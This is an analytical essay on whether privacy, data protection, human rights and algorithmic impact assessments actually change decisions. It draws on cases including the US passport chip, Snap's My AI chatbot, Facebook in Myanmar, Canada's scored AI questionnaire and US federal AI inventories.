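### One statute, two agencies

Bamberger and Mulligan compared how two US departments assessed the same technology under the same Act. Both departments wanted to put radio chips, which can be scanned without contact, into travel documents. The State Department planned to put one in every new American passport, holding the passport's printed details and a digital photograph. The Department of Homeland Security planned to put one in the arrival and departure form that foreign visitors carry, as part of US-VISIT, its programme for recording who enters and leaves the country.

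The State Department's PIA for the passport was about a page and a half long. It did not mention the radio chip, name any privacy risk or discuss an alternative. Yet officials had been discussing "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the owner's knowledge, since January 2003. The department did not order tests of the passport's vulnerability until February 2005, several months after finishing the PIA. That month it also published a proposed rule that rejected encryption on the grounds that the chip held only what anyone could read on the passport's data page. This reasoning did not address skimming. A thief has to get hold of a passport to read the page, but might read the chip from a distance and learn that the person carrying it is American.

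The final rule changed the passport by adding shielding in the cover to prevent skimming, an access code to block unauthorised readers, and encryption of the signal. These are substantial safeguards, but little of the credit belongs to the PIA. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union was pressing for encryption, and that internal documents it had obtained showed Canada, Germany and Britain raising the same concern. The redesign delayed the passport by a year, and the department never examined whether a radio chip was the right technology.

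Homeland Security wrote two PIAs for US-VISIT, of eight and 33 pages, although OMB let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held only foreigners' data. The PIAs described the system's architecture, how data flowed and who could see it, and listed each threat with its safeguard. The chip in the visitor's form would hold only a number that pointed to a record in the department's database. After the first PIA, the department's chief privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, which were concerned about how long the department would keep the data and how visitors could correct errors. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, points from these meetings and from experts' comments appeared in later PIAs and in the final design.

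Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the E-Government Act, complained that the Department of Homeland Security had not done the assessment before developing the system. In 2007 the department dropped the radio chips. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the PIA process greatly helped the scrutiny that led to that decision, but the department's stated reason was that the chips could not do their main job. A chip in a form shows that the form has left the country, but somebody else may be carrying it.

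Bamberger and Mulligan give three reasons why the departments differed. The first is status. The law required Homeland Security to have a chief privacy officer. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who held the post, reported directly to the secretary, belonged to the senior leadership and prevented the department and the White House from editing her office's PIAs. At the State Department, the assistant secretary for administration was formally responsible for privacy but had many other duties, and the post was vacant for more than a year from 2005. The second reason is staff. Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people who had worked on privacy elsewhere, and placed privacy officers inside operating units, including US-VISIT itself. The third is outside oversight, which Kelly partly created by persuading the secretary to set up a committee of experts from business and universities. Officials had to explain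 their projects to people whose views they could not predict.

The explanation is plausible, though two cases cannot separate the three causes. Homeland Security was also a new department without settled habits, and part of the account of Kelly's influence comes from an interview with Kelly. Later events give the explanation some support. After Kelly left, the post stayed vacant for ten months, and according to the paper the next officer was less assertive and less expert. At the State Department, a witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2008) that the privacy programme had lacked "vision, direction and resources" for several years.

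Homeland Security had produced the better assessment, but the State Department would have ranked higher on completion figures. For 2006, State reported complete or current PIAs for 151% of the systems that needed one, an impossible number that came from confusion over definitions. Homeland Security lacked a compliant PIA for 76% of its systems. Across the government, agencies reported that 16% of covered systems had no complete or current PIA. An official would have learned very little from these numbers about whether the law was working.

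### What auditors found in DPIAs

The most useful recent audit of DPIAs covers the EU's own institutions, which follow a parallel law with almost the same requirements. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) reports that their regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), questioned 72 bodies and asked each for its last two DPIAs, or its last ten in the case of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat. The request covered only DPIAs on which the body had decided not to consult the EDPS. Thirty-one bodies had never done a DPIA or had none that qualified. The EDPS received and analysed 79 DPIAs.

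| What the EDPS looked for | DPIAs, out of 79 |
|---|---|
| Fell short of assessing the risks to people's rights and freedoms | 37 (47%) |
| Lacked the minimum content on necessity and proportionality | 15 (19%) |
| Documented input from the body's data protection officer | 45 (57%) |
| Documented that officer's advice on whether to consult the regulator | 26 (33%) |
| Documented consultation of representatives of the people affected | 3 (4%) |

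Nearly half of the documents therefore failed at the main task of a DPIA. Some bodies had assessed risks to the wrong party. They relied heavily on methods from information security, which deal with events such as a hacker stealing the data or a server failing. These methods miss the harm that a system does when it works as planned. For example, an attendance system that records every visit to the toilet may be secure and still invade people's privacy.

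A swap test would reveal many of the faults. The EDPS found "lots of box-ticking", risk scores with no explanation of how they were reached, and one DPIA that referred to "possible measures" without naming any. It also warned bodies against simply copying their suppliers' documentation when choosing safeguards. In several cases, staff identified a risk while deciding whether they needed a DPIA but left it out of the DPIA itself, often because the template had no place for it.

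For data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), checklists with full written instructions, examples and counterexamples worked better than spreadsheets, especially when the person completing them had to give a reason for each tick. García Sánchez concludes that good templates do not guarantee good DPIAs but that bad ones "invariably make for bad DPIAs". None of the best practices identified by the European Data Protection Supervisor came from an outsourced DPIA.

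The number of assessments has grown quickly, from 17 at the previous survey in 2020 to a total of 242 since 2018. But 41 of the 72 bodies had done one or none. The results cover only administrative data, since the EDPS left out police and judicial work, where mistakes can do more harm. And because the audit assessed documents, we cannot tell from it how many of these bodies changed a system while writing a poor DPIA.

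There is less evidence about companies, because the GDPR does not require them to publish or register their DPIAs. Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, surveyed practitioners in spring 2025 and analysed 29 responses, mostly from large organisations in business, public services, education and research. Ninety percent used text templates, two respondents used specialised DPIA software and one used AI. Only 17% said their assessment team included a representative of the people affected. Seven percent said their organisation published the results, although 41% would share them with outside parties on request.

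More than half of the respondents rated their DPIAs good or very good, and only one called them poor. Yet 59% named lack of time among their biggest difficulties, 41% did not list a change in the process as a reason to review a DPIA, and 7% never reviewed one. Hansen and colleagues recruited through professional networks, so the respondents probably take DPIAs more seriously than most. They may have rated their DPIAs as generously as the British planning officers rated environmental reports, but nobody has checked these DPIAs.

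Reuse is also common, with about a third of respondents consulting other DPIAs to identify risks and 41% doing so to find safeguards. Hansen and colleagues want more reuse, through shared libraries of DPIAs, and mention a tool that carries DPIA results over into a FRIA. Sharing could help a small organisation spot a risk it would have missed, but it could also lead organisations to copy lists of risks that don't fit their own systems.

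### Why few DPIAs reach a regulator

Prior consultation under Article 36 was supposed to bring the hardest cases to a regulator before launch. The EDPS had said it did not expect many consultations under its parallel rule, but García Sánchez reports that it expected "definitely more than the ones received". Several institutions said they had never consulted the EDPS because their safeguards always reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

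That may be true of some of them, but it is hard to accept as a general explanation when 37 of the 79 DPIAs that bodies had kept from the regulator did not properly assess the risk. Organisations also have an incentive to grade the remaining risk as medium rather than high. If they grade it as high, they have to wait for the regulator's advice and may have to change their plans. If they grade it as medium, they can start at once, and a regulator will normally find out only if something goes wrong. The weakest assessments are unlikely to reach a regulator, because an organisation that has overlooked a risk has no reason to report it.

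### South Wales Police and facial recognition

In Britain, a court examined a DPIA because a member of the public sued. South Wales Police used AFR Locate, which compared faces from live cameras with a watchlist and deleted the images that did not match. New Law Journal (2020) reports that the system scanned Ed Bridges while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest against the arms trade. Bridges, with the civil rights group Liberty, challenged the police on several grounds, including the quality of the DPIA.

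The High Court accepted the police's DPIA, though according to *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, it "just about passed muster". The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, joined the appeal and argued that the DPIA dealt mostly with technical operation and hardly at all with privacy. The Court of Appeal judges in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) thought some of this criticism unfair, because the police had explained how the system worked, acknowledged that it could intrude on privacy, and said they meant to scan as many people as possible.

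The DPIA also failed because the police had assumed that their use of the system respected the right to private life. The court found that it did not, because no rule adequately limited whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could set up the cameras. One watchlist category covered any person "where intelligence is required". The court held that, because the police had missed these gaps, they had also failed to assess the resulting risks and plan measures against them.

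This DPIA was not boilerplate, because its account of how the police used the cameras would have fitted few other systems. Its weakness was a mistaken legal judgement, and the court treated the faulty DPIA as the "inevitable consequence" of faulty rules. A better-written DPIA under the same rules would also have failed. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to how much detail a court will demand, but it shows that a specific and fairly candid assessment can miss the main problem.

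The court required a change of practice. To keep scanning crowds lawfully, the police needed limits on watchlists and locations, and a new DPIA could only describe those limits. The only revision recorded in the judgment was to a separate policy document on sensitive data, which the police had rewritten before the appeal to follow new guidance from the regulator. The court did not reject facial recognition as such. GDPR Report's *Facial recognition technology used unlawfully by South Wales Police, court rules* (2020) notes that the judges upheld three of Bridges's five grounds of appeal but still considered the use of the technology proportionate.

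### Snap's chatbot

The case of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, allows a closer comparison because the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) obtained five successive versions of one DPIA. Snap began to consider a chatbot in January 2023 and launched My AI, built on OpenAI's language models, for paying subscribers on 27 February. It finished the first DPIA three days before that launch. It wrote the second in April, six days before it opened the chatbot to all UK users, and two more in May. When the ICO informally asked to see the DPIA, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". The ICO then used its legal powers to demand every version.

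Snap's first four DPIAs were cursory. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap assessed the risks in a table that rated likelihood and severity in single words, without giving reasons. For users aged 13 to 17, the entries were "probable", "significant" and "high", which would fit almost any online service for teenagers. Snap also rated the risk that remained after its safeguards as "high", marked it as "accepted" and did not consult the regulator. About 35% of the chatbot's daily UK users in the first weeks were in that age group, yet neither of the two DPIAs written before the launches contained any safeguard specifically for them.

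In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice proposing to make Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until it produced a DPIA that met the legal standard. Snap sent a fifth version seven weeks later. It traced the data step by step through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements, and stated how long each kind of data would be kept. It examined seven risks, explained each rating, and discussed safeguards that Snap had considered and rejected. It also assessed the risks to teenagers separately. The ICO accepted this version and closed the case in May 2024.

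Snap added two modest safeguards to My AI after the ICO's preliminary notice. In December 2023 it introduced a new version of the notice that users see when they first open the chatbot. Earlier DPIAs had relied on a warning in this notice against sharing sensitive information, but Snap had later removed it, leaving the warning only on a support page. The ICO found that the fifth DPIA once again matched what users saw. By February 2024 parents could also switch the chatbot off on their teenager's account.

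Much of the rest changed only in the documents. For example, the fifth DPIA described a safeguard that already existed, since by July 2023 Snap was sending OpenAI a signal when a user was under 18. Snap also changed the risk to teenagers from "high" to "medium" to correct what it said was a recording error, not because it had made the chatbot safer. It said that its staff had settled on "medium" at meetings before the launch, but someone had written "high" and nobody noticed in four versions. A senior executive confirmed this in a signed statement. The ICO remarked on inconsistencies in Snap's account but accepted it, and so found no breach of the duty to consult.

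If Snap's explanation is right, the company did deliberate, and the DPIA was a bad record of it. Snap also said that its detailed risk assessments were in other internal documents. But a DPIA that was wrong four times on its most important question cannot have been much use to anyone who relied on it. If the explanation is wrong, Snap knowingly launched a product it considered a high risk to children. The ICO could not tell from the DPIA which was true and had to rely on testimony.

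The ICO also accepted Snap's DPIA without endorsing everything in it. Snap had concluded that people would, if anything, be more cautious with a chatbot than with a search engine. The ICO treated this discussion as evidence that Snap had considered the matter, but did not decide whether the conclusion was reasonable or whether Snap's use of the data was lawful. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) urged companies to deal with such risks before bringing a product to market. Snap did not produce an adequate DPIA until nearly nine months after launch, and never had to suspend the chatbot.

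### Supervised self-regulation or form-filling?

Binns (2017), in *Data protection impact assessments*, defends this arrangement. He treats the DPIA as "meta-regulation", in which organisations regulate themselves and a public authority supervises how they do it. A regulator cannot study every database in the country, and the people who build a system know it best, so it makes sense to have them find the risks and choose the safeguards, as long as someone can check their work and intervene.

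The legal scholar Ari Waldman reached a bleaker conclusion after interviewing engineers, lawyers and privacy staff in the American technology industry. He published this work between 2018 and 2021, before companies such as Meta began to automate their risk reviews. Waldman found that privacy barely entered into the design of many products. Engineers tended to think of it narrowly, as giving users notice or keeping data secure, while compliance staff produced the assessments, policies and training records that showed the company had a process. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible forms that a law requires without changing how it works. Waldman presented his early findings as a counterpart to Bamberger and Mulligan's more hopeful research on privacy officers in companies.

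Waldman's account fits the ordinary DPIA better. The EDPS found the same confusion of privacy with security in public bodies, so the confusion does not require a profit motive. Snap's first four DPIAs and the State Department's PIA also fit Waldman's account. But Snap's new notice and parental switch, which followed pressure from a regulator, are evidence that privacy assessments can be more than form-filling. The changes to US-VISIT are less certain evidence of this.

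Those two cases are also what Binns's theory would predict, since in both an outsider with some authority read the assessment. This seldom happens. Supervised self-regulation needs a supervisor who sees the assessments, but the main legal route for this, prior consultation, depends on organisations reporting themselves. The known successes are also a biased sample, because assessments that nobody outside the organisation has read rarely enter the literature.

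When the ICO read Snap's assessment, it checked that Snap had considered each risk and given reasons, but mostly declined to judge whether the reasons were good. This restraint is reasonable, because regulators know less about the product than the company does. But it lets a company meet the standard partly by writing fuller reasons for a product it has already launched. The notice and the parental switch mattered because anyone could check them in the app, without relying on Snap's description.

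## Did human rights impact assessments change decisions?

Most companies that carry out a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) do so voluntarily. They choose and pay the assessor, decide how much of the result to publish, and report on their own follow-up. The clearest case of an HRIA changing a product is one Google commissioned while still designing the product. Companies have also made changes after assessing past harm, but often years later and alongside measures they had begun for other reasons. Laws that require assessments of rights or equality have had most effect where a court or regulator was willing to reject an empty one.

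### Where the method came from

Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, trace the human rights impact assessment (HRIA) to a 1994 proposal for assessing health policies. It became popular after 2011, when the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under the Principles, which are not legally binding, all companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means assessing their actual and potential effects on people's rights, acting on the findings, checking whether the action works, and telling people what they have done. An HRIA is a thorough way to do the first of these steps, but due diligence also requires the other three.

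After an EIA, an authority weighs the environmental damage against the project's benefits. A human rights assessor starts from international treaties and asks whose rights the company might harm. Because those people are entitled to have their rights respected, the Guiding Principles call for "meaningful consultation" with them. Article 27 of the AI Act does not call for such consultation.

Offsets also work differently in human rights assessment. An authority may let a road builder fill one wetland if it restores another, but under the Guiding Principles, a company cannot make up for exposing one user to violence by giving a million others a place to speak. Rights sometimes conflict, as when removing a threatening post limits someone's speech. Under human rights law, the limit must be necessary and proportionate, so assessors still face hard judgements but cannot settle them by adding up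 gains and losses. If a company cannot address every harm at once, the Principles say it should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's military killed thousands of Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, and drove hundreds of thousands out of the country. After studying posts on 43 Facebook pages, UN investigators concluded that coordinated online hate campaigns had preceded and accompanied the attacks. Facebook commissioned an assessment from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy that works with large companies. For its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people between May and September 2018, after the worst of the violence.

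Facebook published BSR's report in full and accepted its main criticism. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, admitted on Facebook's behalf that it had not been "doing enough" before that year to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. But many of the measures in its response were already under way. Earlier in the year, Facebook had promised to hire at least 100 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages, and by November it had hired 99. In the last quarter of 2017, it found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before users reported it. That share rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third, so most of the improvement came before BSR had finished.

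Facebook took other steps after the report. By August 2020 it had begun giving data to UN investigators. It adopted a human rights policy in 2021 and published its first annual human rights report in 2022. BSR had recommended all three steps, although the UN investigation and public anger were also pushing the company in that direction.

BSR's recommendations to Facebook also varied in how specific they were to Myanmar. One was to keep supporting the country's switch to Unicode, the international standard for encoding text. This fits only Myanmar, the one country with a large online population that had not adopted the standard. Its older encoding made hate speech harder for software to detect. Other recommendations, such as adopting a human rights policy or bringing in Facebook's programme for women entrepreneurs, could appear in a report on almost any country. Opinio Juris' *Human rights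 impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a legal commentary, called the report "anodyne" and disagreed with journalists who had read it as a confession.

BSR had not audited Facebook and did not judge whether its policies worked in practice. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports a later test of them. Between August 2025 and July 2026, researchers collected 232 Facebook posts that they considered serious enough for international law to allow or require restrictions. More than half targeted the Rohingya. After a month, 132 were gone. The researchers reported the other 100, and Facebook removed three, then another 13 on appeal, which left 84 of the original 232 (36%) online.

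The sample was not random, the researchers could not tell whether Facebook or its author had deleted a post, and they had no comparable figures from 2018, so we cannot tell from the test whether moderation has improved since BSR's report. But users in Myanmar who report a hateful post that has already been up for a month seem to have little chance of getting it removed.

### Meta in India

Meta, the parent company known as Facebook until 2021, was much less open about India. In late 2019 it commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to assess its platforms there, after civil society groups criticised how it handled hate speech. The firm interviewed 40 people, surveyed more than 2,000 and ended its research in June 2021. In January 2022 campaigners were still asking for the report, in a letter published as APC's *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022). In July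 2022 Meta released a four-page summary it wrote itself.

In the summary, Meta said that Foley Hoag had made recommendations on oversight, content moderation and products, but did not say what they were. It listed its own measures, such as employing reviewers for 21 Indian languages, without linking them to specific recommendations. The most contentious question was whether Meta's moderation was biased, and Meta said the assessors had reached no conclusion on it. TIME noted that Meta's most senior executive in India had resigned in 2020 after the Wall Street Journal reported that the executive had intervened to keep ruling-party members' accounts online.

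One of the interviewees, the legal scholar Ritumbra Manuvie, told TIME that Foley Hoag had heard very clearly how fringe groups used Facebook to hunt down couples of different faiths, but the summary does not mention this. Meta said it published only a synthesis to reduce security risks, which is a good reason to withhold names and places but a weak one for withholding every recommendation. Meta told Human Rights Watch (2022) that it had no plans to publish more, so outsiders cannot check how good Foley Hoag's report was or whether Meta followed it.

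### Google's celebrity recognition tool

Google brought in BSR before launch. It was developing a tool that recognises celebrities in video, for sale to media companies. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) sets out recommendations alongside what Google intended to do about them:

- Google would include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily being in the public eye.
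- Celebrities could ask Google to remove them from its database.
- Google would sell only to approved customers in media, entertainment or sport who declared an acceptable use.
- Customers could use the tool only on professionally filmed material that they owned or had consent to use.

*Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019) reports that Google adopted all four measures before launch. Google Cloud agreed that BSR's input had played "an essential role" in shaping the tool and its policies.

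These are real restrictions on who can buy the product and what they can do with it. But the evidence that BSR caused them comes from BSR and its client, Google, and only a summary of the assessment is public. Google had announced in 2018 that it would not yet sell general-purpose facial recognition, so it might have restricted this tool anyway. BSR warned that such tools may recognise people of some races more accurately than others, but it did not review the performance data, which Google examined separately. BSR also noted that Google would see little of how customers used the tool.

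| | Facebook in Myanmar | Meta in India | Google's celebrity tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | 2018, after the violence | 2020–21, after public criticism | 2019, before launch |
| **Publication** | Full report | Four-page summary by Meta | Summary by BSR |
| **What the company did** | Continued hiring reviewers; later adopted a policy and annual reports | Listed its measures but not the recommendations | Restricted customers, footage and the people in the database |

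Timing probably explains part of the difference, since Google could write limits into its contracts before any customer had signed one. Google's problem was also much easier. It was designing a narrow product for businesses, whereas Facebook already had about 20 million users in Myanmar, some of whom were using it to incite violence.

Assessing early helps less if the company has already made the main decision. In March 2019, Meta announced that it would extend end-to-end encryption across its messaging apps, so that only the sender and recipient could read a message. Seven months later, it commissioned BSR to assess the plan. BSR made 45 recommendations on how to introduce encryption safely, and Meta eventually promised to implement 34 of them.

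### Counting recommendations

BSR wrote in its Myanmar report that carrying out the recommendations is "far more important than the assessment itself". Companies rarely publish enough to show whether they followed the recommendations. Meta's follow-up to BSR's assessment of how the company moderated posts about Israel and Palestine in May 2021 is an exception. In its final update, Meta (2025) reported that it had "fully implemented" 16 of the 21 recommendations, was still working on one and would take no further action on four.

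That count overstates the assessment's effect. The 16 include four things Meta was already doing before the assessment, so at most 12 of the 21 recommendations can have led to something new. Meta also labels commitments "complete" when it has carried them out only in part. One recommendation that did lead to something new concerned Arabic dialects, and since November 2024 Meta has had a system that sends posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. But Meta dropped a proposal to measure how much hate speech attacks particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources and other priorities.

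Companies choose whether to publish a count like this, and a company that ignored its assessor has little reason to publish one. Researchers have no list of unpublished HRIAs and no comparison group of similar products launched without an HRIA. The best-documented cases come from a few large technology companies, and BSR did most of those assessments. These cases are good evidence that an HRIA can change a product, but we cannot use them to estimate how often that happens.

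A company can also make a major decision without publishing an assessment. In January 2025 Meta loosened its hate speech rules, reduced automated removals and began to end its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, wrote in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had not told the public what, if any, human rights due diligence it had done beforehand. In its next annual human rights report, Meta (2026) listed these changes among the ways it had addressed the risk that its moderation might limit free expression. The report's list of main risks still came from a 2022 assessment.

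### Compulsory due diligence and trade assessments

France made human rights due diligence compulsory for its largest companies in 2017. A company with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" that maps its risks. Campaign groups including Sherpa and ActionAid France reviewed the first plans in 2019 and found many of them vague and incomplete.

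In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, partly because its risk map was too general to show which risks to address first. An appeal court upheld the ruling in June 2025. The first court left the choice of specific safeguards largely to the company, much as the US Supreme Court had done for the Forest Service in *Robertson*. But a company in France now has a legal reason to make its risk map specific to its own business.

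The EU adopted a similar duty in 2024 and narrowed it before any company had to comply. The original directive covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. Under a deal lawmakers reached in December 2025, it will cover only those with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and it will not apply until July 2029, so evidence of its effects is years away. Deployers may have even less to fear under the AI Act, because its article on penalties does not list the duty to carry out a FRIA, as Lasek-Markey and Hogan point out.

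The EU also assesses how its trade agreements may affect human rights, but sometimes too late. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in the talks with Vietnam because the Commission had refused to carry out a specific HRIA. The Ombudsman criticised the Commission again over Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, because negotiators reached a political agreement in 2019 before consultants had finished the sustainability assessment meant to inform the talks.

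### Equality assessments in the British courts

British public bodies must have "due regard" to equality when they make decisions. Many record how they did this in an equality impact assessment, which considers how a plan would affect groups such as women, disabled people and ethnic minorities. In November 2012 the prime minister, David Cameron, told business leaders that the government was "calling time" on these assessments and called them "tick-box stuff". Officials could stop writing them if they had properly considered equality in some other way.

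In a 2008 case about post office closures, the High Court had already held that a public body must consider equality "in substance, with rigour and with an open mind", and that ticking boxes was not enough. The same year, Ealing council in west London had to defend in court a plan to fund a single domestic violence service for the whole borough. The plan threatened Southall Black Sisters, a specialist organisation for Black and Asian women, and the council had not properly assessed this before settling on its policy. The council withdrew the decision during the hearing.

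A win in court may be only temporary. In 2013 the Court of Appeal overturned a decision to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people to live at home. Officials had not made clear to the minister how badly closure might affect the people it supported. The government reconsidered, again decided to close the fund, and won the next case. It closed the fund in 2015.

The court that rejected South Wales Police's data protection assessment also found that the force had breached its equality duty. The police had completed an initial equality assessment of their facial recognition system, but the judges found this insufficient because the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not excuse the police from checking.

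### Risk assessments by large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced a large set of public assessments. Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their "systemic risks" every year, including risks to fundamental rights. Outside auditors examine the companies' compliance, and the companies must publish reports. The first public reports appeared in late 2024, and DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024) soon raised doubts about their timing, completeness and format. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that regulators had given no guidance on method, so each company reported in its own way.

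Many of the reports are long but not very informative. ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026) found that three rounds of reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X often ran to more than 100 pages, yet relied on vague statements of risk, gave fundamental rights less attention than other risks and often lacked evidence for their claims. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the first round largely neglected platform design and was vague about data and methods.

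*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, compared how company reports from late 2025 and a year earlier covered risks to elections and public debate. It found no substantive progress. Companies mostly blamed bad actors, such as foreign propagandists, and said little about how their own ranking systems might amplify harmful material. They listed many safeguards but gave no baseline figures or measured results, so readers could not tell whether the safeguards worked. LinkedIn did consider whether its design might make harm worse, but largely concluded that its professional character protected it.

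Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, which amounts to a swap test because much the same text was used for two different services. Some overlap is legitimate because the services share an owner and many rules. But Liberties and EPD found no meaningful discussion of Instagram's political influencers or its many young users, differences that a separate report should cover. Both organisations campaign for stricter enforcement and chose their own benchmarks, but readers who disagree with them can still check the reports for missing figures and duplicated text.

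Regulators have responded cautiously to the reports as a whole. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, published an overview of the first round in 2025 but expressly declined to judge companies' compliance. Liberties and EPD feared that platforms would take this as a sign that regulators would be patient. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board needs to examine companies' claims critically and draw on outside research. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published its second report in July, with a section on the DSA's role in protecting minors.

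The European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, has gone further in individual cases. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. It had not submitted a risk assessment first, and the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them, and that August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

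In July 2025 the Commission provisionally found that the shopping platform Temu had based its assessment on general information about its industry instead of specific details about its own marketplace. The Commission could also draw on evidence from outside the assessment. Mystery shoppers had found that Temu was selling baby toys and small electronics that did not comply with EU rules.

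## What have assessments of AI systems achieved so far?

Assessments have changed some AI systems and helped to end a few, but public records seldom show which ones. In the best-documented case, Amsterdam gave up a welfare-fraud model after a live trial contradicted earlier tests. Canada has the most precise procedure. The US federal government has a much larger set of records, but most of its entries on impact assessment are blank. Colorado repealed its assessment requirement before it took effect.

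### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and publish the result before they put an automated decision system into use. The AIA is an online form with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains how the form turns the answers into a score.

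The risk answers are worth up to 169 points, and their total is the raw impact score. Questions about data (55 points) and about effects on people (52) count for most of it. The safeguards are worth up to 77 points, and their total is the mitigation score. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 of them, gets a 15% reduction in its raw score. With 61 points it gets no reduction at all. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level:

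| Level | Score | Peer review | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Required | The system may decide alone |
| III, high | 51–75% | Required | A person |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Required, in a stricter form | A person |

Some duties apply at every level, such as taking legal advice before development, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

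Suppose a system scores 93 of the 169 risk points, or 55%, which puts it in level III. If its safeguards earn 62 points, the form deducts 15% of the risk score, lowering it from 55% to 46.75%. This moves the system to level II, where it may decide cases without a person. Only level III systems with raw scores up to about 59% can drop to level II this way, but for them a single mitigation point can determine whether an official has to look at each case.

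The scoring reasonably treats a well-guarded system as less dangerous, but it has two weaknesses. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consults nobody can still get the reduction if it earns 62 of the remaining 67. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is prudent for safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no points, but it also means that a department that knows less about its system's risks can end up with a lower impact level.

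Canadian departments score their own systems, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* finds that similar tools elsewhere also rely on self-assessment. Peer review provides a partial check, but it starts only at level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. One level I system, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, had a raw score of 30 points and needed neither peer review nor a notice to the people affected. In a level II assessment, the immigration department, IRCC (2023), noted that it might keep its system's rules secret to protect the immigration system, in which case outsiders could read its answers but not check them against the rules.

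Canada's procedure could produce good evidence of substantive effectiveness, because a department should complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and a researcher could compare the two versions to see what had changed. But the department has to publish only the second version. When the researcher Joanna Redden catalogued about 300 federal uses of AI and automation in 2024, the government had published fewer than 20 assessments, though many of those uses did not need one because the directive covers only administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* includes monitoring of how departments apply the directive, and better assessment of human rights impacts, on the agenda of a review that began in 2024.

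### Blank fields in the US inventories

US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. In April 2025 OMB told them to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses, including an impact assessment, testing before launch, monitoring and a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using any system that fell short.

The combined federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies marked 445 as high-impact. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, agencies reported that they had completed impact assessments for 37 of the high-impact uses (8%) and were working on assessments for 91 (20%). They gave no answer for the other 317 (71%).

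A blank field doesn't prove that an agency skipped the assessment. The safeguards also don't apply to systems that are not yet in use, and many of the 445 were not. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, but only 90 of those were in operation by April 2026. The department then filled in the compliance fields for all 90, but the combined file may not include those updates. Even if all 90 were blank in that file, filling them in would still leave about half of the 445 without an answer. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at high-impact systems in use and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

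A year earlier, by December 2024, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses that could affect people's rights or safety, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. The fall from 80% to 8% is probably too steep to be explained by a change in practice alone. The definition had changed, and agencies may have reported less. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that Veterans Affairs had published more about its safeguards in 2024, and that the missing detail made her less confident that staff were taking care.

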